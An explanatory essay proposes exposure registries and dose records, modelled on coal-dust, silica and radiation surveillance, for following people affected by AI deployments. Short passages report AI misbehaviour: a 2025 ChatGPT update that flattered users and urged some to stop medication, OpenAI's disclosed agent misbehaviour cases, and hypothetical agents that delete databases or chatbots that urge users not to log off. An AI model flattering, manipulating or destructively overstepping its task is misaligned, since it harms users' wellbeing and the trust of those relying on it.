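# Exposure registries and medical surveillance of workers as a model for logging and following up AI deployments

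## How exposure registries and medical surveillance work

An exposure registry lists people who have been exposed to a known hazard and records when and how much each person was exposed, so that someone can follow them up. Medical surveillance means examining such a group repeatedly and analysing the results for each person and for the whole group, to guide prevention. Both belong to occupational health, the branch of medicine that deals with harm from work. One programme of this kind in the United States has examined coal miners since the early 1970s.

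People who work under AI systems, or who talk to one every day, may also come to harm so slowly that nobody would notice it in any single week. Whether the occupational model could help them depends on how its parts work, which is clearest in the case of coal and silica dust.

### One miner and five terms

Suppose a man of 22 takes a job as a roof bolter in an underground coal mine. He drills into the rock overhead and pins it so that it does not fall, and he breathes the dust. An exposure registry lists him in his first weeks, while he is healthy, because of where he works. The entry records his mine, job, dates and, if anyone has measured it, the dust level in the air he breathes. He and the other miners on the list form a cohort, a defined group that researchers follow over time.

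In medical surveillance, a clinic X-rays a miner's chest and tests his breathing, then repeats both tests every few years. A doctor compares his latest X-ray with the earlier ones. An epidemiologist compares his results with those of everyone else in the mine. If the roof bolters' lungs are scarring faster there than at other mines, the dust controls in that mine are probably failing.

Screening is narrower than surveillance and means testing people without symptoms to find disease early in each person. If our miner has a scan for lung cancer at 60 because he smoked, he benefits if it finds a tumour, and nobody needs to draw any conclusion about the mine. Perret, Miles and colleagues (2020) insist on this distinction in *Respiratory surveillance for coal mine dust and artificial stone exposed workers*, a position statement for the lung specialists of Australia and New Zealand. Everyday usage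 is looser. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal institute that runs the coal programme, explains it to miners under the title *Black Lung Screenings*, although the institute pools and studies the results, which makes the programme surveillance.

Active case-finding means examining exposed people for signs of harm, often after a first case has been found. When a doctor diagnoses one roof bolter, health officials can examine everyone who worked beside him in the mine, before any of them would have thought of seeing a doctor. Under passive reporting, officials wait for a doctor to send in a diagnosis. Some Australian states used active case-finding among stonemasons who cut artificial stone for kitchen benchtops. Such efforts achieve little if the test is not sensitive enough. Perret and colleagues cite a review of 78 such masons in Queensland diagnosed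 with silicosis, the lung disease that silica dust causes. Of the 78, 34 had a normal chest X-ray, and doctors had relied on CT scans to find the disease.

A disease registry lists people with a given disease, regardless of what is known about their exposure. Our miner is added to it only after a doctor diagnoses him. Perret and colleagues wanted a national registry of every confirmed case of dust disease in Australia. A disease registry alone cannot give the rate of disease, because it doesn't record how many people were exposed. Twelve cases from one mine are far more alarming if 60 people worked there than if 6,000 did. An exposure registry supplies the number of people exposed, which is called the denominator.

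### Dust and delay

*A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016) describes how the dust from cutting coal, a mixture of coal, rock and crystalline silica (the mineral in quartz and sand), scars miners' lungs. The coarser grains settle in the main airways and trigger mucus, and the miner coughs them up. Grains of about 2.5 microns or less reach the air sacs. The immune system attacks them but cannot remove coal or silica, so the inflammation becomes chronic and scar tissue replaces lung tissue. Silica causes this scarring more readily than coal does. The scars start as nodules one or two millimetres across, a condition called simple coal workers' pneumoconiosis, or black lung. In some miners they progress to masses more than a centimetre across. This severe form, progressive massive fibrosis, causes permanent shortness of breath and can be fatal.

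The time between exposure and detectable harm, called the latency, is usually many years. In *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners*, Myers, Blackley and colleagues (2026) counted 195 miners with the severe form of pneumoconiosis among 30,319 underground miners whom the coal programme examined between 1991 and 2024. Of these 195, 149 had spent at least 25 years underground. The study excluded retired miners, so its count omits disease that first shows in retirement. Intense exposure can shorten the latency. Stonemasons who cut artificial stone, for example, may fall ill within five years.

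A yearly count of injuries misses harm of this kind. The National Academies' *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health* (2018) notes that silicosis and lung cancer do not appear in the annual government survey of injuries and illnesses reported by US employers, because these diseases take so long to develop. Exposure has to be recorded as it happens, because by the time lung scarring is visible, a miner may have worked for several companies, some of which no longer exist, and nobody can go back to measure the dust from years earlier.

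### The coal miners' programme

In 1968 members of the United Mine Workers of America went on strike for protection from dust and for a fund to support disabled miners. The next year Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act (the Coal Act). The Act limited dust in the air, required four inspections a year of every underground mine, set up a compensation procedure, and created the Coal Workers' Health Surveillance Program. NIOSH has run the program ever since, apart from a shutdown in 2025.

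New miners must be examined within 30 days of starting work and again after three years. If the three-year examination shows lung disease, a follow-up within the next two years is also compulsory. Later examinations are voluntary. About every five years, each mine has a six-month window in which its miners and contractors can be examined free of charge at a NIOSH-approved clinic or a mobile unit that NIOSH sends to the coalfields. The clinic takes a chest X-ray and, under a 2014 rule, also does spirometry, which tests how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The miner fills in a work history that gives total years underground and the usual job at each mine. Myers and colleagues had to use those job titles and years as a proxy for the dose of dust.

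B Readers, physicians who have passed a NIOSH examination in the task, then classify the film on the International Labour Office (ILO) scale. They compare it with a set of standard films and rate how densely small spots cover the lungs, from category 0 to category 3. The reader writes down two figures, the category chosen and the one seriously considered as an alternative. A mark of 1/0 means the reader chose category 1 but seriously considered 0, and it is the lowest mark that counts as black lung. A spot larger than one centimetre counts as the severe form. The scale makes it possible to compare a film from 1975 with one from 2015.

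NIOSH mails the result to the miner within 12 weeks and, if the miner agrees, sends a copy to the miner's doctor. It does not send the result to the employer, and contacts the employer only if the miner uses the right to move to a less dusty job.

The programme's value for miners as a group took decades to emerge. The figures below are for miners with about 25 years or more underground, long enough for a slow disease to show. Arnold gives the figures for the severe form and the estimate for the early 1970s. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on international studies of prevalence* gives the later figures for black lung as a whole.

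| Period | Black lung, all forms | Severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | about a third | nearly 3.5% (1974) |
| Around 2000 | 5.4% (1996–2002) | 0.33% (2000) |
| 2010s | 10.0% (2013–2017) | 3.23% (2012) |

*Comparison of the Cumulative Incidence Rates of Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis*, a study of Chinese collieries, quotes American figures showing that the share of miners with black lung, across all lengths of service, fell from 11.2% in 1970–1974 to 2.0% in 1995–1999. Anyone who stopped monitoring miners in 1995 would have concluded that black lung was no longer a problem. But the severe form then became about ten times as common over twelve years, nearly returning to its level when the dust limits were new.

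In the early 2000s Edward Petsonk, a lung specialist who evaluated films for the programme, thought he was seeing more of the severe form. The programme had files on miners from every coalfield, so he and his NIOSH colleagues could check, and in 2005 they published evidence of clusters of fast-moving disease, several of them in Appalachia. Myers and colleagues later found that 8.4% of underground miners in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia had black lung, compared with 1.5% in the rest of the country, and that 1.3% had the severe form, compared with 0.1%. Longer careers account for part of the gap, but after adjustment for years underground, miners in the three states were still 3.9 times as likely to have black lung and 10 times as likely to have the severe form. People who had ever operated a continuous miner, the machine that cuts the coal, had three times as much severe disease as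 people who never had.

Numbers like these show where a problem is, but not what caused it. Most researchers favour silica as the explanation. The thick seams are largely gone, and to reach the thin ones companies cut through more of the surrounding rock, which is rich in quartz. Studies of lung tissue from miners with fast-moving disease have found heavy loads of silica. Mines may also have understated their dust levels. A former foreman told Arnold that mine officials had instructed him to alter dust measurements, and that the crew used to put the monitors under air vents when an inspector was on the way. A spokesman for the mining industry denied that companies tell employees to ignore safety standards. Whoever is right, the episode shows why a system that already measures dust should also examine lungs, since it is easier to hide a bad reading from an inspector than a two-centimetre scar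 from a radiologist who has no stake in the mine.

The percentages are based only on miners who came to be examined, and by one estimate less than a third take part. If sick miners came forward more readily than healthy ones, the programme would exaggerate the disease. NIOSH researchers tested for this and reported in 2014 that their figures probably did not overstate the prevalence and might understate it. Death counts, which do not depend on who attends, also suggest that the programme does not exaggerate the disease. In *Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths*, Mazurek, Dodd and colleagues (2025) counted 1,754 deaths in the United States from 2020 to 2023 associated with the disease, which dust control can prevent.

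### The silica rules

The United States handles silica exposure outside the mines differently. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most workplaces, makes each employer responsible for medical surveillance and bases that duty on measured exposure. eCFR's *Respirable crystalline silica*, the standard for general industry (29 CFR 1910.1053), sets a limit of 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift, and an "action level" at half of that. An employer must offer free medical surveillance to every employee whose exposure will be at or above the action level on 30 or more days a year. Exposure is calculated without regard to respirators, so workers who wear them still qualify.

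OSHA's separate standard for construction (29 CFR 1926.1153) uses a different trigger. The employer must offer the examination to anyone who has to wear a respirator under the rule on 30 or more days a year. For many building tasks the standard prescribes the controls and the respirator directly, so the employer may never have sampled the air. Required respirator use is a cruder criterion than measured exposure, but a foreman can apply it without a laboratory.

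The examination is the same under both standards. Within 30 days of first assignment, the employee can have a medical and work history, a physical examination that concentrates on the lungs, a chest X-ray that a B Reader classifies on the ILO scale, a lung function test, and a test for latent tuberculosis. A recent examination of the same kind can replace it. Everything except the tuberculosis test is offered again at least every three years, or sooner if the clinician advises it. If the X-ray is classified as 1/0 or higher, the clinician recommends seeing a specialist. The employee receives a full report. The employer receives only the date, confirmation that the examination met the standard, and any limits on respirator use, unless the employee consents in writing to sharing more.

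The silica rules define who qualifies more exactly than the coal programme does, and they call for more frequent examinations. But each employer keeps its own exposure and medical records, and no institute receives all the X-rays the way NIOSH does for coal. A rise in silicosis across a hundred small workshops could therefore go unnoticed even if every workshop followed the rules.

The general-industry standard was in force in the federal code as of 10 August 2026. Littler, an employment law firm, lists public hearings on OSHA proposals from that month, and neither silica standard is among them. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) regulates mines separately. It issued a silica rule in 2024 with its own medical surveillance requirements, but a federal appeals court stayed the compliance deadlines. In April 2026 MSHA indefinitely postponed related amendments and delayed enforcement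 of the new requirements. On 10 November it proposed a revision. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026), the proposal would change the medical surveillance and exposure monitoring but keep the levels of 50 and 25 micrograms.

### What AI deployments leave behind

AI systems generate far more records than coal mines did. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that arises once a system is in use into three kinds, according to what it describes and who tends to hold it.

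Integration data show which companies build AI models into products, in which industries and regions, and how heavily each company uses them. The firms that host the models usually hold these data. Integration data also include deployment registers, which are lists of AI systems in use with details of who runs them, where and for what purpose. The city of Amsterdam publishes one.

Application usage data describe what happens when people use a particular product. The typical example is the usage log, a time-stamped record of individual interactions with a system or decisions it makes. The company behind the application usually has this log. Hosting companies often process the same data, though their customers expect privacy. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, there may be no one who can collect logs at scale.

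Data on impacts and incidents include surveys of affected groups, economic indicators, and incident reports. Each incident report describes one harmful or nearly harmful event. Civil-society groups started most of the public incident databases and gather much of the material from the press and other open sources.

Stein and colleagues wanted governments to connect the three kinds of data so that an analyst could trace an incident back to the kind of use that produced it. Eighteen months later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists collecting and linking these data as an unsolved problem. It reports that integration data are limited and that researchers often have to piece them together from surveys and voluntary statements. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish anonymised usage statistics. Application developers keep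 and share logs inconsistently and seldom follow a common standard. Incident databases are incompatible with each other, and contributing to them is voluntary.

If an AI deployment were a cutting machine used in mines, integration data would be a list of the mines that bought it, usage data would be its running hours, and incident reports would be newspaper stories about miners who fell ill. All three would help an investigator, but they would not include a list of who worked at the machine, X-rays from before those miners started, or an arrangement to examine them again in five years. Better linking would not produce that list if the linked data are totals by sector and region. Anonymising the published statistics protects users, but it also makes it impossible to find the same person again, which a registry needs to do. So far nobody appears to run a registry that follows people exposed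 to an AI deployment over time. Logs, incident databases and single studies exist, but anything beyond them is still a proposal.

### Two invented cases

Two invented cases will serve to test the proposal. They differ in nearly everything that matters to a registry.

In Case A, which is invented, an employer runs its warehouses with an AI system that schedules shifts and sets the pace of work, down to how many items each person should pick in an hour. It applies to 20,000 workers. The software firm is the provider, the organisation that supplies the AI system. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use on or for people. The workers are decision subjects, people about whom an AI system produces an output without their using it. Much of the data needed to follow them up already exists. The payroll lists every exposed person, with dates, so the denominator is known. The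 usage log contains every target the system has set, and the employer already records injuries. But there is no record linkage, the matching of entries about the same person in separate data sources, and no examination that would detect exhaustion or a worn shoulder before it became an injury.

Case B, also invented, is a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for company, with 5 million users, some of them teenagers. One firm is both provider and deployer. It stores every conversation, which records exposure in more detail than any dust sampler could, but it identifies users only by account, whereas the employer in Case A knows its staff by name. One person may hold three accounts, two sisters may share one, and a 13-year-old can enter any date of birth. Suppose parents and journalists report 40 teenagers who became seriously distressed after months of use. If the service has 20,000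 teenage users, that is at least one in 500. If it has a million, the reports amount to one in 25,000, and some teenagers would have become distressed in those months without any chatbot. The firm does not know which figure is closer to the truth. It also cannot follow users after their accounts close, and some accounts may close because the user has come to harm.

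## Deciding whether an AI deployment needs a registry

Most hazards never get a registry. From 1989 to 2000 the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which investigates the health effects of hazardous waste, ran a National Exposure Registry of people who had lived near chemicals such as benzene and dioxin. According to *The Site Selection Process for the National Exposure Registry*, by Gist, Burg and Radtke, staff had reviewed more than 3,000 contaminated sites and approved only 22 by the time it was written. Nobody could open a registry for every AI deployment either, so someone has to choose the few that warrant one and use cheaper methods for the rest.

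### Five tests

There is no official checklist for deciding whether a workplace needs an exposure registry. In 2011 Schulte, Mundt and colleagues, in *Exposure Registries*, considered a registry for workers who handle nanomaterials and found no widely accepted criteria for occupational registries. The fullest published criteria come from ATSDR's work with communities. In *Considerations Before Establishing an Environmental Health Registry*, Antao, Muravov and colleagues first ask whether a registry is acceptable, which requires that the problem matters enough, the registry has a clear purpose and no existing source could answer the same question. They then ask whether it is feasible, given the money, staff, time and means of reaching the people concerned. They treat these as factors to weigh, not as rigid rules. Together with the occupational literature, these factors can be summarized as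 five tests.

A deployment needs a registry only if it poses a plausible hazard, though the hazard need not be proven. Antao and colleagues count uncertainty about the consequences of a confirmed exposure as a reason to start a registry. They add that the exposure must carry a clear element of risk, because everyone is exposed to something.

The exposed people must be identifiable, and their exposure must be measurable. *Exposure Registries* (Schulte and Kaye, 1988) describes a nearly ideal case. In the 1970s an industrial chemical, polybrominated biphenyl, got into livestock feed in Michigan, and in 1976 officials enrolled about 4,600 people. The exposure had been short, the chemical stays in the body for life, and laboratories can measure it. Waste sites rarely meet these conditions, and Gist and colleagues often had to drop a site because nobody had taken samples until the exposure was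 over.

The harm must also be slow or diffuse enough to need years of records. Antao and colleagues give a chlorine leak at a poultry plant in Arkansas as a case that did not warrant a registry, although it exposed 600 workers and put 170 of them in hospital. Doctors already knew what chlorine does, the plant had personnel and medical records, and there was no particular reason to follow the workers for years. The destruction of the World Trade Center in 2001 warranted a registry because it exposed a large part of lower Manhattan to a mixture of noxious substances and to horrific events, and nobody could predict the effects.

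Finally, there should be something useful to do for the people found, though how much is disputed. ATSDR (1995) sets strict terms for what it calls medical monitoring, the periodic testing of people near a waste site. The agency will start a programme only if research on humans already links the exposure to a specific health effect, and that effect has a simple, established test and an accepted treatment or other intervention. One reason for being strict is that testing for a rare condition can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have a condition, and a test catches 90% of those who have it but wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. The test finds 90 real cases and raises 990 false alarms, so only one positive result in twelve is correct.

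Schulte and Kaye set a far lower threshold. They would open a registry if some people had probably been exposed to a harmful substance. It would run for a limited term, with periodic reviews, and close if it no longer served a purpose. They did not think a means of prevention had to exist first, since many exposed people want to know whether they show signs of harm, even if counselling is all anyone can offer. They also warned that officials might set up a registry to appear busy while avoiding a better but politically harder remedy.

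The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because ATSDR was deciding when to examine people and Schulte and Kaye were deciding when to list them. A pointless examination can frighten someone or lead to risky further tests, whereas a pointless list wastes money and takes away some privacy. Listing people is also harder to postpone, because they move away and records disappear, while an examination can wait until there is a good test.

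### What incident reports pick up

The cheaper alternative is to collect reports of harm as they come in. The AI Incident Database publishes reports that people submit, and the OECD's monitor gathers AI-related news headlines from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries in such collections are typically news events that can involve any AI system. Adding them up therefore gives little more than an approximate count of news events.

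What counts as one incident also varies. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* counts a Danish study of about 54,000 psychiatric patients as one incident, and a news story about one person's bad experience would also count as one. The entry's summary and the reasons for its classification are both marked as AI-generated.

Developers also publish incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had released 19 cases in which its agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had misbehaved. Engineers can learn a lot from these cases about how agents go wrong, but they can't tell from them whether agents misbehave once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million. Outsiders also depend on the company to find and publish the cases.

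Some researchers want governments to collect such reports systematically, as they already do for medicines and aviation. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose adverse event reporting for AI, in which a public body receives standardized reports from developers, users and others. Its designers must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and how soon, who sees it, and what penalties and protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and keep the rest voluntary, because broad or vague duties can discourage people from reporting or produce too much poor data. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, argues that such a system could start small and would not necessarily need a new agency.

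Dai and colleagues propose a different scheme, aggregated individual reporting, which covers one AI system at a time. Anyone the system affects can report a bad experience. The organisation in charge pools the reports over time and acts when it finds a pattern. A hospital, for instance, might collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up consultations and discover that it tends to make mistakes when a patient takes medicines on a schedule. Dai and colleagues knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

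The case for both proposals is that users run into problems developers did not think to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. At around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises, with spiritual delusions that had built up over weeks of conversation. Those accounts did not lead to a similarly quick correction. Dai and colleagues suspect that the problem was harder to fix and that individual stories put less pressure on a company than a flood of similar complaints. If they are right, informal reporting works worst for harm that develops slowly, which is the kind registries are for.

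### Why reports do not yield a rate

*Characteristics of national registries for occupational diseases* distinguishes an alert function, which is to discover new links between work and disease, from a monitor function, which is to track how common a known disease is and in which groups. Incident reports can raise an alert. They cannot do the monitoring, because the number of reports depends on three quantities at once:

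reports = N × p × r

Here N is the number of people exposed, p is the share of them who are harmed, and r is the share of those harmed whose cases are reported. An analyst who has only the reports cannot work out p. In Case B, the invented companion chatbot, the 40 distressed teenagers reported could be all there are, or there could be 4,000 if only one case in a hundred is reported. The reporting share also changes over time. A newspaper story about one teenager may prompt ten other families to report their cases, so reports can rise while harm is falling. The firm's usage logs could provide a rough estimate of N, but r would still be unknown.

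The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which Dai and colleagues take as a model, works around this by looking for side effects that people report unusually often for a particular vaccine. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, analysts used the reports to help establish that the extra risk was in younger men. Researchers can use such a signal to decide what to investigate, but they need other data to find out how often the harm occurs. Dai and colleagues describe the same limit in an analysis of Reddit posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but nobody could tell how common such use was without usage data.

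A registry supplies N. It also replaces the unknown r with a measurable quantity, the share of registrants who come in to be examined. That share may be low, as it is among US coal miners, but researchers can at least investigate whether the absences distort the results.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants or monitors workers' performance. The provider must notify a national authority once it establishes that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a serious incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.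 The limit is shorter for deaths and the gravest disruptions. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on. For uses such as hiring and managing workers, the new date is 2 December 2027.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents are extreme, such as a loss of control over a model that leads to someone being hurt or killed. From 1 July 2027, a separate California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without identifying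 any user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

All these laws concern events or counts of events. None requires anyone to list the people exposed or to check on them later. If a worker's shoulder gave out after two years in Case A, the invented warehouse system, the provider would probably never report it under Article 73, because it would have no reason to think that its software was the cause. Someone would have to follow many workers to find out whether it was. In Case B, the Californian count could rise because more users were in crisis, the service had grown, or one user had received the same referral 50 times.

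### Four deployments

The five tests give different results for the two invented cases and two more imagined deployments: a hiring filter that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones, and a coding agent that writes and runs software on a company's computers.

| Test | Case A: warehouse system | Case B: companion chatbot | Hiring filter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
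| Identifiable people | Yes, from payroll | Only by account | Yes, from applications | Mostly not |
| Measurable exposure | Yes, from work targets | Yes, from conversations | Yes, one score each | For the agent's actions, not for people |
| Slow or diffuse harm | Yes | Yes | Hidden, but seldom slow | Mostly immediate |
| Something useful to do | Yes | Partly | Yes, without follow-up | Yes, without follow-up |
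| Result | Registry | Limited-term registry of volunteers | Audit | Incident reports |

Case A passes every test. Fast, repetitive lifting strains joints no matter who sets the pace, and the employer can slow the pace or change the shifts. *Medical surveillance, exposure registries, and epidemiologic research for workers exposed to nanomaterials* (Trout and Schulte, 2010) calls employee rosters de facto registries but warns that they may lose track of people who leave. In a warehouse, the people who leave could be those worn out by the pace, so the employer would have to keep former workers on the list.

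Case B does not meet the identity criterion, and it would be alarming if the firm tried to identify 5 million people to protect them. The firm could instead invite users to give their names and join a registry for two or three years, with a review at the end, much as Schulte and Kaye suggested. Volunteers' records would not give a reliable rate for all users, but they would show whether the same person gets better or worse over months of use, which anonymous reports cannot show.

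The hiring filter needs an audit. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so complaints are unreliable evidence, but the employer holds every application and score. An auditor can use these records to compare rejection rates between groups without contacting anybody. Antao and colleagues would count the records as an alternative data source, which weighs against a registry. A registry could become worthwhile if several hundred employers used the same vendor's filter. The same people might then be turned down everywhere and stay out of work for years, and no single employer's records would show it.

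Most of the coding agent's failures resemble the chlorine leak. If the agent deletes a customer database, the company will usually find out quickly and can identify the command from the log. Incident reports are the right tool for such failures, and the 19 cases from OpenAI are useful for this purpose. The agent could conceivably also cause slower harm, for example if programmers who rely on it gradually lose their skills. A study of a few hundred programmers could test that at far less cost than a registry, and Antao and colleagues recommend a focused study wherever one would answer the question.

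### The objection from common harms

Silicosis has one known cause and leaves recognisable scars, but the harms that people attribute to AI have many possible causes and no distinctive signs. Warehouse workers had bad shoulders before software set their pace, and teenagers became depressed before there were chatbots. A registry would fill up with these common complaints, and a critic may reasonably ask what anyone would learn from it.

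ATSDR's experience supports the critic. ATSDR's *National Exposure Registry (NER)* describes four groups of registrants: 1,143 people exposed to benzene in Texas tap water, 250 exposed to dioxin, and 4,280 and 4,489 exposed to the solvents trichloroethane and trichloroethylene, respectively. Interviewers asked them 25 questions about their health, and the agency compared the answers with a national survey. All four groups reported more anaemia and more urinary tract disorders than expected. Because different chemicals appeared to cause the same common complaints, the method of asking is an obvious possible explanation, and ATSDR conceded that differences in data collection might explain the excess in three of the groups. It could not show that any of the chemicals had caused the complaints. Schulte and Kaye had already warned that registries are weak tools for studying rare diseases after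 low exposure, because too few people fall ill and the wait may be impractically long.

Even so, officials have set up registries for suspected hazards before. Schulte and colleagues list World Trade Center dust, military service in the Gulf War and the tremolite asbestos of Libby, Montana, among the examples. The World Trade Center registry enrolled 71,434 people and asked about asthma and post-traumatic stress, which are both common and have many other causes. Researchers could still learn something by comparing registrants with one another. Rescue and recovery workers who had worn respirators on the day of the attack were less likely to report breathing problems five or six years later than those without adequate protection. The finding is open to doubt because these were volunteers answering from memory. But they had all answered the same questions in the same registry, which avoids the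 weakness of ATSDR's comparison with a national survey.

This kind of comparison requires a record of how much exposure each person had. Antao and colleagues call the lack of adequate individual measurements the most serious limitation of the National Exposure Registry. AI deployments are better able to measure each person's exposure. The employer in Case A could compare the shoulders of workers with a target of 90 items an hour with those of workers who had a target of 140, although the system might have given the higher targets to people who were already stronger. Case B is harder because unhappy teenagers may talk to the chatbot more, which would make heavy use a result of the distress as well as a possible cause.

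The objection is therefore a good reason not to examine millions of chatbot users for depression and blame the chatbot for every case, but a much weaker reason not to keep a list. Nanomaterials posed a similar problem in 2011. Animal studies suggested that carbon nanotubes could scar the lungs, but nobody knew which diseases, if any, to expect in workers. Schulte and colleagues argued for recording the workers anyway, even if the first entry was only a yes or no to whether someone worked in a plant that made or used the materials. Employers already had the personnel records, and reconstructing such records later had proved difficult in other industries. If a later study found harm, researchers and doctors would know whom to contact.

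## Recording who was exposed, to what and how much

A yes-or-no record of exposure is enough to start a list of exposed workers, as Schulte and colleagues proposed for nanomaterials. Comparing heavily exposed workers with lightly exposed ones requires an estimate of each person's dose. Occupational health has four ways to estimate dose, and they get less reliable the further the measurement is from the person.

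### From badges to memory

Radiation workers have the best records. A radiographer or a welder in a nuclear plant wears a dosimeter, a small badge that registers radiation, and a laboratory reads it at regular intervals. In Canada the laboratories send the readings to Health Canada's National Dose Registry, which has records going back to the early 1950s. The registry adds up each person's doses across employers, so a contractor who works at three plants in a year has one total. Regulators need that total because the legal limits apply to a person's combined dose from all workplaces. A nuclear energy worker in Canada may receive at most 50 millisieverts in one year and 100 over five years.

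Even a register like this can mislead if records go missing. A study of nuclear workers in 15 countries found a raised risk of cancer, and the Canadian data accounted for much of it. In 2014 Zablotska, Lane and Thompson re-examined those data and found the increase only among about 3,000 early employees of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. They concluded that the most likely reason was that some of these workers' dose records had never reached the registry. Missing records can make radiation look more dangerous than it is, because people who had high doses appear to have had low ones.

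Dust is harder to measure than radiation. A worker can wear a pump that draws air through a filter for a whole shift, and a laboratory weighs the dust and measures how much of it is silica. Employers usually sample a few people in each job and assign the result to everyone in that job. Two roof bolters on the same crew therefore get the same figure even if one always stands upwind. A sample also covers one day out of hundreds, and the former foreman's story about monitors under the air vents suggests how misleading that day can be.

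Where nobody took samples, researchers use a job-exposure matrix, a table that assigns an exposure to each job in each period. FINJEM, a matrix from the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health, gives the share of workers exposed and their average level of exposure for each combination of occupation, substance and period. A researcher needs only a person's job titles and dates, so the method is cheap and works even for people who have died. Its weakness is that it assigns the same exposure to everyone who held the same job in the same period.

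The last resort is to ask people what jobs they did, as the coal miners' programme does with its work history form. People forget dates, and sick people tend to search their memories harder than healthy people, which can make a harmless job look dangerous. Researchers often combine the two weakest methods by asking people which jobs they held and then using a job-exposure matrix to estimate the dose.

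### Adding up a dose

For a slow disease such as silicosis, the usual measure is cumulative exposure. Researchers multiply the concentration in each period by its length in years and add up the results:

D = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + cₙtₙ

Suppose the roof bolter breathes air containing 0.10 milligrams of silica per cubic metre for five years, then 0.04 for ten years after the mine improves its ventilation, and finally 0.01 for ten years in a less dusty job.

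D = (0.10 × 5) + (0.04 × 10) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 mg/m³-years

Someone who worked for 20 years at OSHA's limit of 0.05 would have the same total, and so would a stonemason who breathed 0.5 for two years. But the stonemason could be seriously ill before the miner had any symptoms, so a good record keeps each concentration and its dates as well as the total.

The cruder methods can get our miner's dose badly wrong. If a matrix assigned all roof bolters 0.05 in every period, and the researcher didn't know the miner had changed jobs, the estimate would be 1.25, a quarter too high. If the miner forgot to mention his first five years, the estimate would be 0.5, half the true dose.

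### What a dose of AI could be

Sadowski (2025) argued in *You vs. the robot factory*, a talk to the American Public Health Association, that occupational health can treat AI much like any other hazard at work. Sadowski prefers the term "trained algorithm" because it describes a specific process. An algorithm has no physical substance that a laboratory could measure, and it can injure a body only through something else, such as a robot arm it controls or a pace of work it sets. It can, however, create psychosocial hazards directly.

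A psychosocial hazard is any aspect of how work is designed or managed that makes stress more likely. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a paper for the International Labour Organization, discusses intrusive surveillance, loss of autonomy, and the collection of too much data with too little explanation. These conditions may be widespread. The paper cites a survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six high-income countries, 74% of whom said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. But these tools don't necessarily use AI, and managers are not the people they put under the most pressure.

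Workers in Case A, the invented warehouse, receive a physical dose and a psychosocial one. The physical dose is the lifting, and an ergonomist can count and weigh the items without knowing anything about software. Sadowski's claim that established methods of exposure assessment work without expertise in AI is convincing for this dose, but less so for the psychosocial one. Hygienists measure fine silica dust because they know that the fine grains reach the air sacs, but nobody knows which feature of a pace-setting system or a chatbot does the damage, if any does, so it is unclear what to count.

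Hours of use are the easiest unit of exposure to record but also the crudest, since an app can stay open while its user is asleep. Messages are better evidence of contact, but a one-word reply counts as much as a page. A warehouse worker may never type anything to the system that manages him, so it makes more sense to count the decisions he receives from it. These vary greatly in importance, and a simple count would record 40 decisions for a worker given a new target every 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift, but only one for a worker dismissed automatically.

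The type of content is probably closest to whatever causes harm. An hour of romantic role-play with a chatbot might affect a lonely teenager in ways that an hour of practising French verbs is unlikely to. The system's output matters most. If a girl writes 50 unhappy messages, that may show only that she is unhappy, but 50 replies urging her not to log off are part of her exposure. Recording this requires a person or another program to read and classify the conversation, which is intrusive and will produce some errors.

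The model version takes almost no effort to record, and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct it later. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering lasted about a week, so ten hours of use during that week were a different exposure from ten hours the week after. Howard and Schulte warn in *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers* that a design flaw can lie dormant until people use the system, and that its source may then be hard to trace. Dated version numbers would at least narrow the search.

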